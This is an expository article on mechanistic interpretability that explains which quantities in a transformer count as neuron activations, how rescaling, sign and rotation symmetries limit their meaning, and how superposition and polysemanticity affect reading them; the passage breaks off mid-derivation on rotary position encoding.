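# Representing and reading neuron activations in transformers

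## Which numbers are called neuron activations

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it produces a probability for every token that could come next. It calculates these probabilities using weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed, and activations, which are intermediate results computed afresh for every text. Researchers who try to explain what happens inside such models often look at activations one unit at a time. They call the unit a neuron and report findings such as "this neuron encodes sentiment".

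Such a finding is based on a number read at one place in the network. Researchers can choose from several places, which give different numbers for the same text, and papers use the word "neuron" for more than one of them.

### One token through a transformer block

The model first replaces each token with a vector of $d$ numbers from a learned table. A stack of blocks then updates the vector. Each block contains an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many papers call a feed-forward network. Neither layer overwrites the vector; each computes an update and adds it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the vector for token $i$ after block $l$ as

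$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $a_i^l$ is the output of the attention layer and $f_i^l$ the output of the MLP. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream, and its individual components are hidden-state coordinates.

The attention layer moves information between positions. Each of its heads computes weights over the current token and the tokens before it, and uses them to average vectors derived from those positions. Some papers treat the coordinates of these vectors as neurons too. The MLP then works on each position separately. Its input at "dogs" in "I love dogs" can already carry information about "love", so a number read at one token can depend on all the text up to that token. MLPs hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), and most research on neurons focuses on them.

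### Plain and gated MLPs

Let $x$ be the vector that enters the MLP: the residual stream after attention, rescaled by a normalisation step. A plain MLP multiplies $x$ by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to $d$ numbers. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons that matter for rare tokens, gives the standard form:

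$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The middle stage is wider than the residual stream, often four times as wide. Each of its units is an MLP neuron. Neuron $j$ owns one row of $W_{\text{in}}$, one bias and one column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and it yields two scalars:

$$z_j = w_{\text{in},j}\cdot x + b_j, \qquad m_j = \phi(z_j)$$

The number before the nonlinearity, $z_j$, is the pre-activation, and the number after it, $m_j$, is the activation. The difference between them depends on $\phi$. The rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, turns every negative pre-activation into zero, so $m_j$ is 0 whether $z_j$ is $-1$ or $-5$. The smoother $\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, gives about $-0.16$ at $z=-1$ and $0.84$ at $z=1$.

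Many newer models use a gated version. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single input matrix with two and multiplied their results together. The most common variant is SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{in}}x\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathrm{Swish}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$ is another smooth function similar to ReLU. The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the total the same. Log-perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error) fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. He offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up these layers, lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU.

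Shazeer chose the design for its prediction quality, and it leaves anyone who wants to read a neuron with more to decide. A gated neuron has a gate value $g_j = w_{\text{gate},j}\cdot x$, the same value after Swish, a linear input value $u_j = w_{\text{in},j}\cdot x$, and the final activation

$$m_j = \mathrm{Swish}(g_j)\,u_j$$

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, records all four. A plain ReLU neuron's activation can't be negative, whereas $m_j$ can have any size and either sign. Papers don't name the scalars consistently. *Prox* calls $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ the "gated nonlinear activation" and the product the "intermediate SwiGLU state", while *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) calls the product the activation of the neuron. With a gated model, it is safest to identify the scalar by its equation rather than its name.

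### The activation as a weight on an output vector

Multiplying by $W_{\text{out}}$ is the same as taking its columns, scaling each by the matching activation and adding them up:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j m_j\, w_{\text{out},j} + b_{\text{out}}$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) interprets this sum by comparing the MLP to a neural memory, which stores pairs of vectors called keys and values. The memory returns each value in proportion to how well its key matches the input. In an MLP, a neuron's input weights are the key and its output vector is the value. The neuron's activation is the weight of that value in the sum, which the paper calls the memory coefficient. *NEAT* (2025) instead defines the neuron as the weighted output vector itself, which makes it a vector rather than a number.

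A neural memory normalises its weights to sum to one, so a strong match leaves little weight for the rest. An MLP doesn't normalise its coefficients, so many can be large together, and a single activation, even a large one, seldom determines what the layer does. In a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, Geva and colleagues found that a typical text produced non-zero coefficients for between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. They also compared the top token for each value vector with the top token for the layer's whole output. In at least about 68% of their examples, the layer's top token matched none of the individual ones.

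Their model used ReLU, so each coefficient was zero or positive, and a memory was either off or on to some degree. A gated neuron's activation can be negative, in which case the neuron adds its value vector with the sign reversed. "Retrieving a memory" is an odd description of that, but $m_j$ is still the exact weight on $w_{\text{out},j}$. How much the neuron writes also depends on that vector's length.

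### A worked neuron

In this example, the residual stream has two coordinates, there is no normalisation or bias, and the MLP receives $x=(2,1)$. The neuron has gate weights $(1,-1)$, linear input weights $(-1,-1)$ and output vector $(0.5,-1)$. The layer's other neurons together add $(0.4,-0.2)$.

| Place of reading | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gate value, before the nonlinearity | $1\cdot 2 - 1\cdot 1$ | 1 |
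| Gate value after Swish | $\mathrm{Swish}(1)$ | 0.73 |
| Linear input value | $-1\cdot 2 - 1\cdot 1$ | −3 |
| Final activation | $0.73\times(-3)$ | −2.19 |
| This neuron's part of the first MLP output coordinate | $-2.19\times 0.5$ | −1.10 |
| First MLP output coordinate | $-1.10+0.40$ | −0.70 |
| First hidden-state coordinate after the block | $2-0.70$ | 1.30 |

A researcher who reads the gate would report that the neuron is on, while one who reads the final activation would report a strongly negative value. A plain GELU neuron with the gate's weights would have an activation of 0.84. The bottom two rows are not activations of this neuron. The MLP output coordinate combines the contributions of every neuron in the layer, and the hidden-state coordinate also includes everything that earlier layers added to that coordinate.

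### What papers take as the neuron

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can refer to a single dimension of any activation, but uses it for the value before the down projection (the multiplication by $W_{\text{out}}$), which is $m_j$. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use the broader meaning, so in BERT base, an early text-representation model, a block's output has 768 neurons and an attention head's output has 64. Narrower definitions conflict with one another. Neurons are components of the hidden-state vector in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), but dimensions of the MLP output in *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026). The meaning of "activation" also varies, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it for the entire residual-stream vector.

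Results can differ greatly depending on where in the MLP the units are measured. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs and scored each unit by its estimated contribution to the choice. They then froze all but the highest-scoring units at their average values and measured how many they had to keep for the model to go on choosing as before. The number was about 100 times smaller with MLP activations than with MLP output coordinates. They hypothesize that the nonlinearity gives the hidden units' axes a special status, which the output coordinates lack, because it acts on each hidden unit separately. This evidence suggests that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features considerably underrated neurons, because they used MLP outputs to represent them.

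### From one scalar to a measurement

After choosing where to read a value, researchers must also decide how to process it. Some use the raw value, while others take its absolute value, rescale it by its mean and spread, or use a threshold to label it "active" or "inactive". Wilam's study of a small Python-code model shows how much the choice of threshold can affect a result. Wilam looked for MLP output coordinates that were active for a construct such as `import` or `break` but inactive when the same keyword merely appeared in a string or a comment. For six single-statement constructs at layer 5, with the same model and prompts, those coordinates made up about 30% of the active set at a threshold of 0.001 and 62.5% at a threshold of 0.5. The higher figure is based on only 16 active coordinates, 10 of which met the criterion.

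Each neuron also has a separate value for every token in a text. Geva and colleagues kept these values separate and treated every sentence prefix as its own example. Sajjad and colleagues describe pooling over the words of a phrase or sentence, or reading only the special token that represents the whole text in BERT-style models. Wilam reads the last token because attention lets it draw on everything before it, but acknowledges that this may capture only part of the signal. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, also read the last token, after training simple classifiers to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from the residual stream at every layer and position. In Llama-3-8B, the classifiers could first predict the answer reliably at the final position.

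Sajjad and colleagues warn that a neuron's value on one input may not reflect its role over a large corpus. For general claims, they represent a neuron as the full list of its values over a dataset. Nobody can read such a list directly. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B over 45,734 texts with some 20 million tokens, and for each neuron they store counts, averages and the 16 most extreme texts in each category. Most published statements about neurons describe a summary of this sort.

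### Polysemantic neurons, and what "encodes" can mean

A neuron often does not correspond to a single concept, although researchers who read activations hope it will. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines polysemantic neurons as neurons that fire in response to many unrelated features. It distinguishes them from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, though superposition may be one cause of polysemantic neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer as neurons that respond to a single feature, and that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

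The definition depends on the word "unrelated", which is hard to measure, and working criteria tend to drop it. Haider and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic if it ranks among the most salient for more than one label. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, the top 30% of neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%. However, two random picks of that size would already share about 30% of their members, and positive and negative film reviews are related subjects. The overlap shows that some neurons are salient for both labels, but it is weaker evidence that they are polysemantic in the original sense.

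*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes neurons as coordinates of the architecture and features as hypotheses about variables the model uses. When researchers say that a neuron "encodes" a feature, they may mean any of at least four relationships between the two.

A neuron *responds to* a feature such as dates if its activation is high on text that contains dates. It *separates* dates from other text if its values on the two kinds of text differ enough to tell them apart, even if its values on dates are not high. For example, a gated neuron whose activation is near −2 on dates and near zero on everything else separates them perfectly, but a search for its highest activations would never find a date. Haider and colleagues rely on separation when they assign different ranges of a neuron's values to different concepts.

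A neuron *promotes* a token if its output vector raises that token's score in the prediction. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) cites a neuron for the token "an", which Miller and Neo identified from its output weights and its correlation with the prediction of "an". A neuron *is used for* something if changing its activation changes what the model does. Arora and colleagues rescaled a single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while the model answered 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and for most of them they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

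Evidence for one sense doesn't carry over to the others. Sajjad and colleagues count only ablation and attribution as causally linked to the model's predictions, not corpus statistics or trained classifiers. Naganna and colleagues studied all four senses for arithmetic. They used classifiers to test decodability, the highest-activating inputs to find what a neuron responds to, projections onto the vocabulary to find what it promotes, and replaced activations to find which ones the model's output depends on. But their classifiers read the whole residual stream, so they separate the answers using a vector of thousands of coordinates, and the result can't be attributed to any single neuron.

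## What the mathematics says a raw activation can mean

The MLP's equations limit what an activation can mean, whatever text the model processes. Two models with different weights can compute exactly the same function and still give a neuron different activations. Because the models behave identically, this difference can't reflect anything about their behavior.

### Scale

Take a plain ReLU neuron and multiply its input weights and its bias by 10. Its pre-activation becomes ten times as large, and so does its activation after ReLU. Then divide the neuron's output vector by 10. The neuron now adds

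$$(10\,m_j)\cdot\tfrac{1}{10}\,w_{\text{out},j} = m_j\,w_{\text{out},j}$$

to the layer's output, which is what it added before. This holds for every input, so all later layers receive the same numbers and the model makes the same predictions. Any positive factor would do in place of 10. *Toy Models of Superposition* mentions this freedom in a footnote, because plots of a network's weights depend on it. The plots there follow a convention in which each hidden unit's largest input weight has magnitude 1.

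The rescaling works only if the nonlinearity satisfies $\phi(10z)=10\,\phi(z)$. ReLU does, but the smooth functions bend near zero and don't:

| Function | $10\,\phi(1)$ | $\phi(10)$ | $10\,\phi(-1)$ | $\phi(-10)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 8.41 | 10.00 | −1.59 | about 0 |
| Swish | 7.31 | 10.00 | −2.69 | −0.0005 |

For a GELU neuron, this freedom to rescale is therefore only approximate. It is nearly exact when the pre-activation is far above zero (at $z=3$, multiplying by 10 after the GELU gives 29.96, and multiplying before it gives 30.00), but it fails around zero.

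In a SwiGLU neuron, the linear input weights can be rescaled without changing the model's output, as long as the output weights compensate. The linear input value $u_j$ is a plain factor in the activation $m_j=\mathrm{Swish}(g_j)\,u_j$, so multiplying $w_{\text{in},j}$ by 10 and dividing $w_{\text{out},j}$ by 10 multiplies the activation by 10 but leaves the model's output the same. The gate weights can't be rescaled this way because $\mathrm{Swish}(g_j)$ is not proportional to $g_j$.

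Rescaling a neuron by a positive factor doesn't change the order of its activations across texts, so we can still compare texts for a single neuron. But it can affect comparisons between neurons. In a ReLU or SwiGLU model, rescaling could move any neuron with a non-zero activation to the top of a ranking by absolute size without changing any of the model's predictions.

Weighting each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector fixes this. The neuron in the earlier example had an activation of −2.19 and an output vector of $(0.5,-1)$, whose length is 1.12, so $|m_j|\,\lVert w_{\text{out},j}\rVert$ is 2.45. Multiplying its linear input weights by ten and dividing its output vector by ten gives an activation of −21.9 and an output length of 0.112, and the product is still 2.45. This product is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. It is a fairer basis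 for ranking neurons, but it doesn't measure importance, because a second neuron may add the opposite vector at the same position, or later layers may barely respond to that direction.

Trained weights are also less arbitrary than the argument might suggest. Developers often add a penalty on squared weights during training. If a factor $\alpha$ rescales a SwiGLU neuron, the penalty on the two weight vectors involved is proportional to

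$$\alpha^2\lVert w_{\text{in},j}\rVert^2+\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\lVert w_{\text{out},j}\rVert^2,$$

which is smallest when the two vectors have equal length. Such a penalty favours one scaling out of all the equivalent ones. But it doesn't give different neurons the same output length, so the weighting is still needed.

### Sign

For the linear input of a gated neuron, the factor can also be negative. Reverse the signs of $w_{\text{in},j}$ and $w_{\text{out},j}$ together, and the activation changes from $m_j$ to $-m_j$ while the neuron's contribution stays the same:

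$$(-m_j)(-w_{\text{out},j}) = m_j\,w_{\text{out},j}$$

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, list this symmetry among the basic properties of gated neurons. If a neuron's activation on dates is −2 in one model, it is +2 in an equivalent model. A strongly negative activation is therefore as much a response as a strongly positive one, and the random initial weights may determine which sign appears.

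Plain neurons don't have this symmetry, because ReLU and GELU treat positive and negative inputs differently. The gate doesn't have it either, since $\mathrm{Swish}(-1)$ is −0.27 but $-\mathrm{Swish}(1)$ is −0.73.

The sign is informative when a researcher reads it together with the weights. The cosine similarity between $w_{\text{in},j}$ and $w_{\text{out},j}$ stays the same under the flip because both vectors reverse, so Gerstner and Schütze keep its sign when they sort neurons into classes. The similarity between $w_{\text{gate},j}$ and $w_{\text{out},j}$ changes sign, so they use only its absolute value.

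Even with the weights fixed, the same positive activation can arise in two ways. Swish returns small negative numbers for negative gate values, so the gate value and linear input can be either both positive or both negative. For example, a gate value of 1 with a linear input of 1 gives 0.73, and so does a gate value of −1 with a linear input of −2.72. The neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream in both cases, even though both inputs have opposite signs in the second case. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which approximating Swish as ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs, clearly fails.

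### Which axes the architecture singles out

Unlike rescaling and sign flips, which change one neuron at a time, a rotation mixes neurons together. Let $z$ be the vector of pre-activations in a layer, and let $R$ be a rotation matrix. If the layer had no nonlinearity, one could replace $z$ by $Rz$, so that every new coordinate blended several old ones, and replace $W_{\text{out}}$ by $W_{\text{out}}R^\top$. The model's output would not change, because $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix. An individual hidden unit would then be no more natural to study than a random mixture of units.

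A rotation and its inverse no longer cancel when an elementwise nonlinearity sits between them. Suppose $z=(1,-1)$. ReLU turns this into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate $z$ by 45 degrees, we get $(1.41,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. ReLU acts along particular axes, so those axes are part of the function that the network computes. Researchers call them a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* reserves the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, on the grounds that asking whether a unit is interpretable makes sense only in such a basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee it.

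Trained models show some evidence of such alignment. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used classifiers to detect compound words from the MLP activations of Pythia-1B, a small open language model. In the first few layers, classifiers generally had lower error when they used the original neurons than when they used the same activations multiplied by a random matrix. If the axes had no special status, the error should have been about the same in both cases.

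The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity of its own. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so changing those matrices can compensate for a change of axes. If the residual vector $x$ becomes $Mx$ for some invertible matrix $M$, every reading matrix $W$ becomes $WM^{-1}$, and every writing matrix $W$ becomes $MW$, the model computes what it did before. The same is true of MLP output coordinates, because the MLP adds its output directly to the stream. Arora and colleagues therefore suspected that the hidden activations were the better unit. The value vectors inside attention heads can be rotated in a similar way.

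Normalisation complicates the argument a little because LayerNorm, a common version, subtracts the average over all coordinates and then applies a separate learned scale to each. Both steps depend on the axes. A version without them gives the same result in any rotated set of axes.

### Residual-stream coordinates that stand out anyway

If the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, a large feature should be spread over all $d$ of them, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude in each. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, that is about 3%. However, Tim Dettmers observed that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other.

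Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They counted a value as an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had at least one outlier over a batch of about 131,000 tokens.

Elhage and colleagues also wanted a test that didn't depend on a threshold, so they chose kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. In a space with many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction look like draws from a normal distribution, and so do the coordinates of a sum of such directions. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should therefore have a kurtosis of 3, the value for a normal distribution. The measured values were far higher, but they fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers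 applied a random rotation to the same vectors. A kurtosis above 3 indicates a privileged basis, though a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out.

They then tested the possible causes. Replacing LayerNorm with a normalisation that treats all rotations alike left the tails just as heavy, if not heavier. Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But when they rotated the trained model's weights, its loss rose by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

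The most informative experiment inserted fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers during training. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers disappeared from the residual stream but remained in the axes the layers computed in. When every read and write had a different rotation, the heavy tails mostly disappeared from those axes too. Both models performed about as well as the original, so the outliers' alignment with the axes looks like an unnecessary side effect of training.

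That left Adam, the algorithm that updated the weights. Adam uses running statistics for each weight to set the size of that weight's updates, so it depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues considered it the most likely cause but didn't claim to have proved it. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compares Adam more closely with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler algorithm. Rotating the parameters, training, and then reversing the rotation produces the same model as training without the rotation if the algorithm is gradient descent, but a different model if it is Adam. Caples, who worked on the follow-up, adds that gradient descent is very unlikely to start aligned with the axes but doesn't oppose alignment. In his account, it is still unclear how Adam's statistics lead features to line up with the axes.

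A hidden-state coordinate can stand out without being a unit of meaning. Ranking these coordinates by raw size tends to return the same few on many different texts, and the experiments don't establish what those few represent.

### One value, several causes

Suppose a researcher has the right axes and has dealt with scale and sign. The activation can still be ambiguous. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of two features, say French text and chess, and let a neuron compute

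$$m=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$$

An activation of 2 can come from any inputs on the line $a+b=2$, including $a=2,\,b=0$; $a=0,\,b=2$; $a=b=1$; and $a=3,\,b=-1$. An activation of 0 narrows down the inputs even less, because it occurs whenever the sum is zero or negative.

When the features are rare, the neuron's activation almost always has a single cause, but the researcher still can't tell which from that neuron alone. For example, if each feature occurs independently on 1% of tokens and is never negative, both are present on about 0.5% of the tokens where the neuron is active. The layer's other neurons can provide the missing information. If two more compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, the three activations are $(2,2,0)$ for French alone, $(2,0,2)$ for chess alone and $(2,0,0)$ for equal parts of both.

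In this example three neurons represent two features, whereas in superposition the features outnumber the dimensions. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each feature has its own direction, an active feature also produces a small reading along any direction that overlaps with its own. This interference reduces accuracy. When features are rare, few are active together, and the loss of accuracy can be smaller than the loss from leaving features out.

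Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores both in one number, $h=f_1-f_2$. A decoder reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. It errs only when both features are present, because they cancel and $h$ is 0. The share of each feature's variance that it recovers is

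$$R^2 = 1-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

or about 99% at $p=0.01$. The best linear decoder recovers 50% however rare the features are. A linear classifier that does poorly on a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks the feature.

### What the toy networks did

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether training produces such arrangements. The networks compress a vector of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and try to reconstruct it:

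$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A network with two dimensions, trained on five features that are always active, keeps the two most important in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When all five are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, the network keeps all of them, and their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Without the final ReLU, networks never store more features than dimensions, however sparse the features are.

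The hidden layer $h$ in these networks is linear, so it has no privileged basis and one could rotate the pentagon freely. The result is therefore about features per dimension, not individual neurons. A further experiment put a ReLU in the hidden layer, with ten features and five neurons. As the features became sparser, polysemantic neurons replaced neurons that each represented one feature, and at some settings a network contained both kinds. But the task was only to copy the input, which the hidden ReLU hindered. When the hidden layer had a bias, training pushed the neurons into the positive range, where ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

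Computing absolute values is a better test because it requires the nonlinearity. Each feature needs two neurons, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons can compute the absolute values of 20 features without sharing neurons between features. In networks with 40 neurons and 100 features, each neuron represented only one feature when features were common. When features were sparse enough, the networks represented more than 40 of them and computed approximate absolute values using neurons shared between features.

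Many of these neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of their highest activations came from the primary feature, while their lower activations had mixed causes. For example, if the weights on two features are $2$ and $-\tfrac12$, an activation of 0.5 could come from the first feature having a value of 0.25 or the second having a value of −1, the most extreme it can take. So the size of an activation does not reliably show how strongly a feature is present, even within a single neuron.

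*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) explains how features divide up the available dimensions. Each feature takes up between zero and one dimension, and the total can't exceed the number available. In the paper's model, many features get either a full dimension or none, depending on how much they reduce the loss. Features share dimensions only when giving any one of them slightly more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount.

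These results show that superposition can arise through ordinary training and is useful when features are sparse. They don't show how much superposition a particular language model has. The toy networks' features were chosen in advance, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes superposition and the mix of neuron types as likely to carry over to real models, and pentagons and other geometry as much less certain to do so.

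### Polysemantic neurons with dimensions to spare

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, although researchers often take them as a sign of it. Shi and colleagues give the simplest counterexample. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane, rotating them together by 45 degrees makes each coordinate respond to both features. The feature directions remain perpendicular, and no information is lost.

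Training can also produce polysemantic neurons by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) studies networks with at least as many neurons as features. Because the weights start out random, each feature is initially connected most strongly to one neuron. If training encourages sparse activations, that neuron tends to become the only one that represents the feature. Two features that start out most strongly connected to the same neuron can therefore both end up represented by it.

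Their earlier write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity*, estimates how often this happens. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, and each pair shares a favourite with probability $1/m$. In half of these cases the two weights have opposite signs, so the features don't interfere with each other and both can stay. This predicts roughly

$$\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features that is 64 neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. Experiments over that range of widths agreed fairly well with the formula. Giving a network one neuron per feature would remove the need for superposition, but avoiding accidents of this kind would take a number of neurons close to the square of the number of features.

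The set-up favours the effect, though. Each training input contained exactly one feature, so the networks never had to tell apart two features that shared a neuron and were present together. A commenter on the write-up predicted that polysemantic neurons would become far rarer, and perhaps vanish, if features occurred together reasonably often. According to the reply, the assumption matters but is fairly realistic, since most unrelated features seldom occur together. The networks were also trained with an explicit penalty on activations, which developers rarely use in practice. The published version reports that noise in the neurons can have an effect similar to the penalty's.

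*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that some neurons may appear to represent several concepts only because the inputs that activate them share a word form. A neuron that fires on both river banks and savings banks may be responding to the word "bank", and a metric that counts its concepts would wrongly count this as superposition.

Listing what a neuron responds to can't establish that its layer is in superposition. For superposition, Shi and colleagues require that feature directions overlap and that a decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Showing that the layer holds more features than dimensions also requires counting the recovered features. In a trained model, researchers have to estimate the feature directions before they can check any of this.

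A layer with superposition can still contain neurons that are not mixtures. Gerstner and Schütze describe *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* as taking a middle position, in which an interpretable feature corresponds to a small combination of neurons, or to just one. In Pythia-1B, the paper found compound words represented in superposition across neurons, but also single neurons that responded specifically to code. The much smaller Pythia-70M had single neurons for the language of a text.

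## Activations inside attention layers

The argument for reading MLP neurons individually depends on the elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each hidden unit separately. Attention layers don't apply such a nonlinearity between collecting vectors from earlier tokens and writing their output. Researchers still report neurons in attention layers, so readers need to know which of a layer's activations could be treated as neurons.

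### The numbers a head computes

Each attention head has four weight matrices. It multiplies the normalised residual vector $x_p$ at position $p$ by three of them to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_p=W_Qx_p,\qquad k_p=W_Kx_p,\qquad v_p=W_Vx_p$$

These vectors are short, with 64 coordinates in GPT-2 Large and 128 in Llama-7B. To update the token at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key at each position it can see. It divides these scores by the square root of the head's width $d_h$, then applies a softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them sum to one. The results are the attention weights. The head averages the values using these weights, and its fourth matrix maps the average back into the residual stream:

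$$\alpha_{ip}=\mathrm{softmax}_p\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_p}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad c_i=\sum_p\alpha_{ip}v_p,\qquad a_i=\sum_{\text{heads}}W_Oc_i$$

A researcher can therefore read a coordinate of a query, a key or a value, an attention weight, a coordinate of the mixed value vector $c_i$, or a coordinate of the layer's output $a_i$. Each of these scalars belongs to a single position, except the attention weight, which belongs to a pair of positions. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a head that attends only to the current and earlier positions has about 500,000 attention weights but 1,000 readings of each value coordinate.

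### Changing the basis of the values

Take any invertible matrix $A$ of the right size, and replace $W_V$ by $AW_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_OA^{-1}$. The attention weights don't depend on either matrix, so they stay the same. They are plain numbers, so $A$ passes through the sum and meets its inverse:

$$W_OA^{-1}\sum_p\alpha_{ip}AW_Vx_p=W_O\sum_p\alpha_{ip}W_Vx_p$$

Multiplying a head's value vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ can change every value coordinate without changing the head's output, provided the output matrix absorbs $A^{-1}$. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the attention output identifies only the product of the value and output matrices. For a head with 128 value coordinates, $A$ has 16,384 entries to choose.

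Suppose a head has two value coordinates and its mixed value vector at some token is $(1,1)$. Let $A$ rotate this vector by 45 degrees onto the first axis:

| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed value vector | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Output vector of coordinate 1 | (2, 0) | (1.41, 0.71) |
| Output vector of coordinate 2 | (0, 1) | (−1.41, 0.71) |
| Written by coordinate 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
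| Written by coordinate 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Head's output | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

A researcher would report that two neurons fire in the original model and one in the rotated model, although the two models behave identically. At another token the counts can reverse, as when a mixed value vector of $(1,0)$ becomes $(0.71,-0.71)$. Weighting each coordinate by the length of its output vector removes the arbitrary scale of an MLP neuron, but it doesn't help here because the rotation also changes the vectors that the two coordinates write and preserves only their sum.

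*GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to search for rotations that make a model easier to store at low numerical precision. In models where several query heads share one set of values, those heads must all use the same rotation.

A training penalty on squared weights doesn't determine a basis either, because it discourages uneven stretching but a rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged. Training could still align features with the value coordinates for some other reason, as the Adam algorithm may do in the residual stream. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, accept claims of such alignment as facts about one particular set of weights, but they want evidence that the pattern is stable across random seeds and training runs before anyone applies the claims more generally.

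An attention head is a definite unit, even though the coordinates inside it are not. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that lists every change to an attention layer's weights that preserves the layer's function, apart from special cases such as two heads with the same query-key product. The list contains changes of basis inside each head and reordering of the heads, but nothing that mixes one head with another.

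### What rotary position encoding fixes

GPT-2 and BERT add position information to the model's input. In these models, multiplying every query by an invertible matrix $B$ and every key by $(B^{-1})^\top$ similarly leaves all query-key dot products unchanged.

Llama and many other recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. It groups the query and key coordinates into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. In the score, a rotation matrix $R$ that depends only on the distance between the two tokens now stands between query and key. After the change of basis, the score is

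$$(Bq)^\top R\,(B^{-1})^\top k=q^\top B^\top R\,(B^{-1})^\top k$$

This equals $q^\top Rk$ for all queries and keys only if $B^\top R=RB^\top$. Within one pair, the matrices that satisfy this condition have the form

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&-b\\ b&a\end{pmatrix}$$

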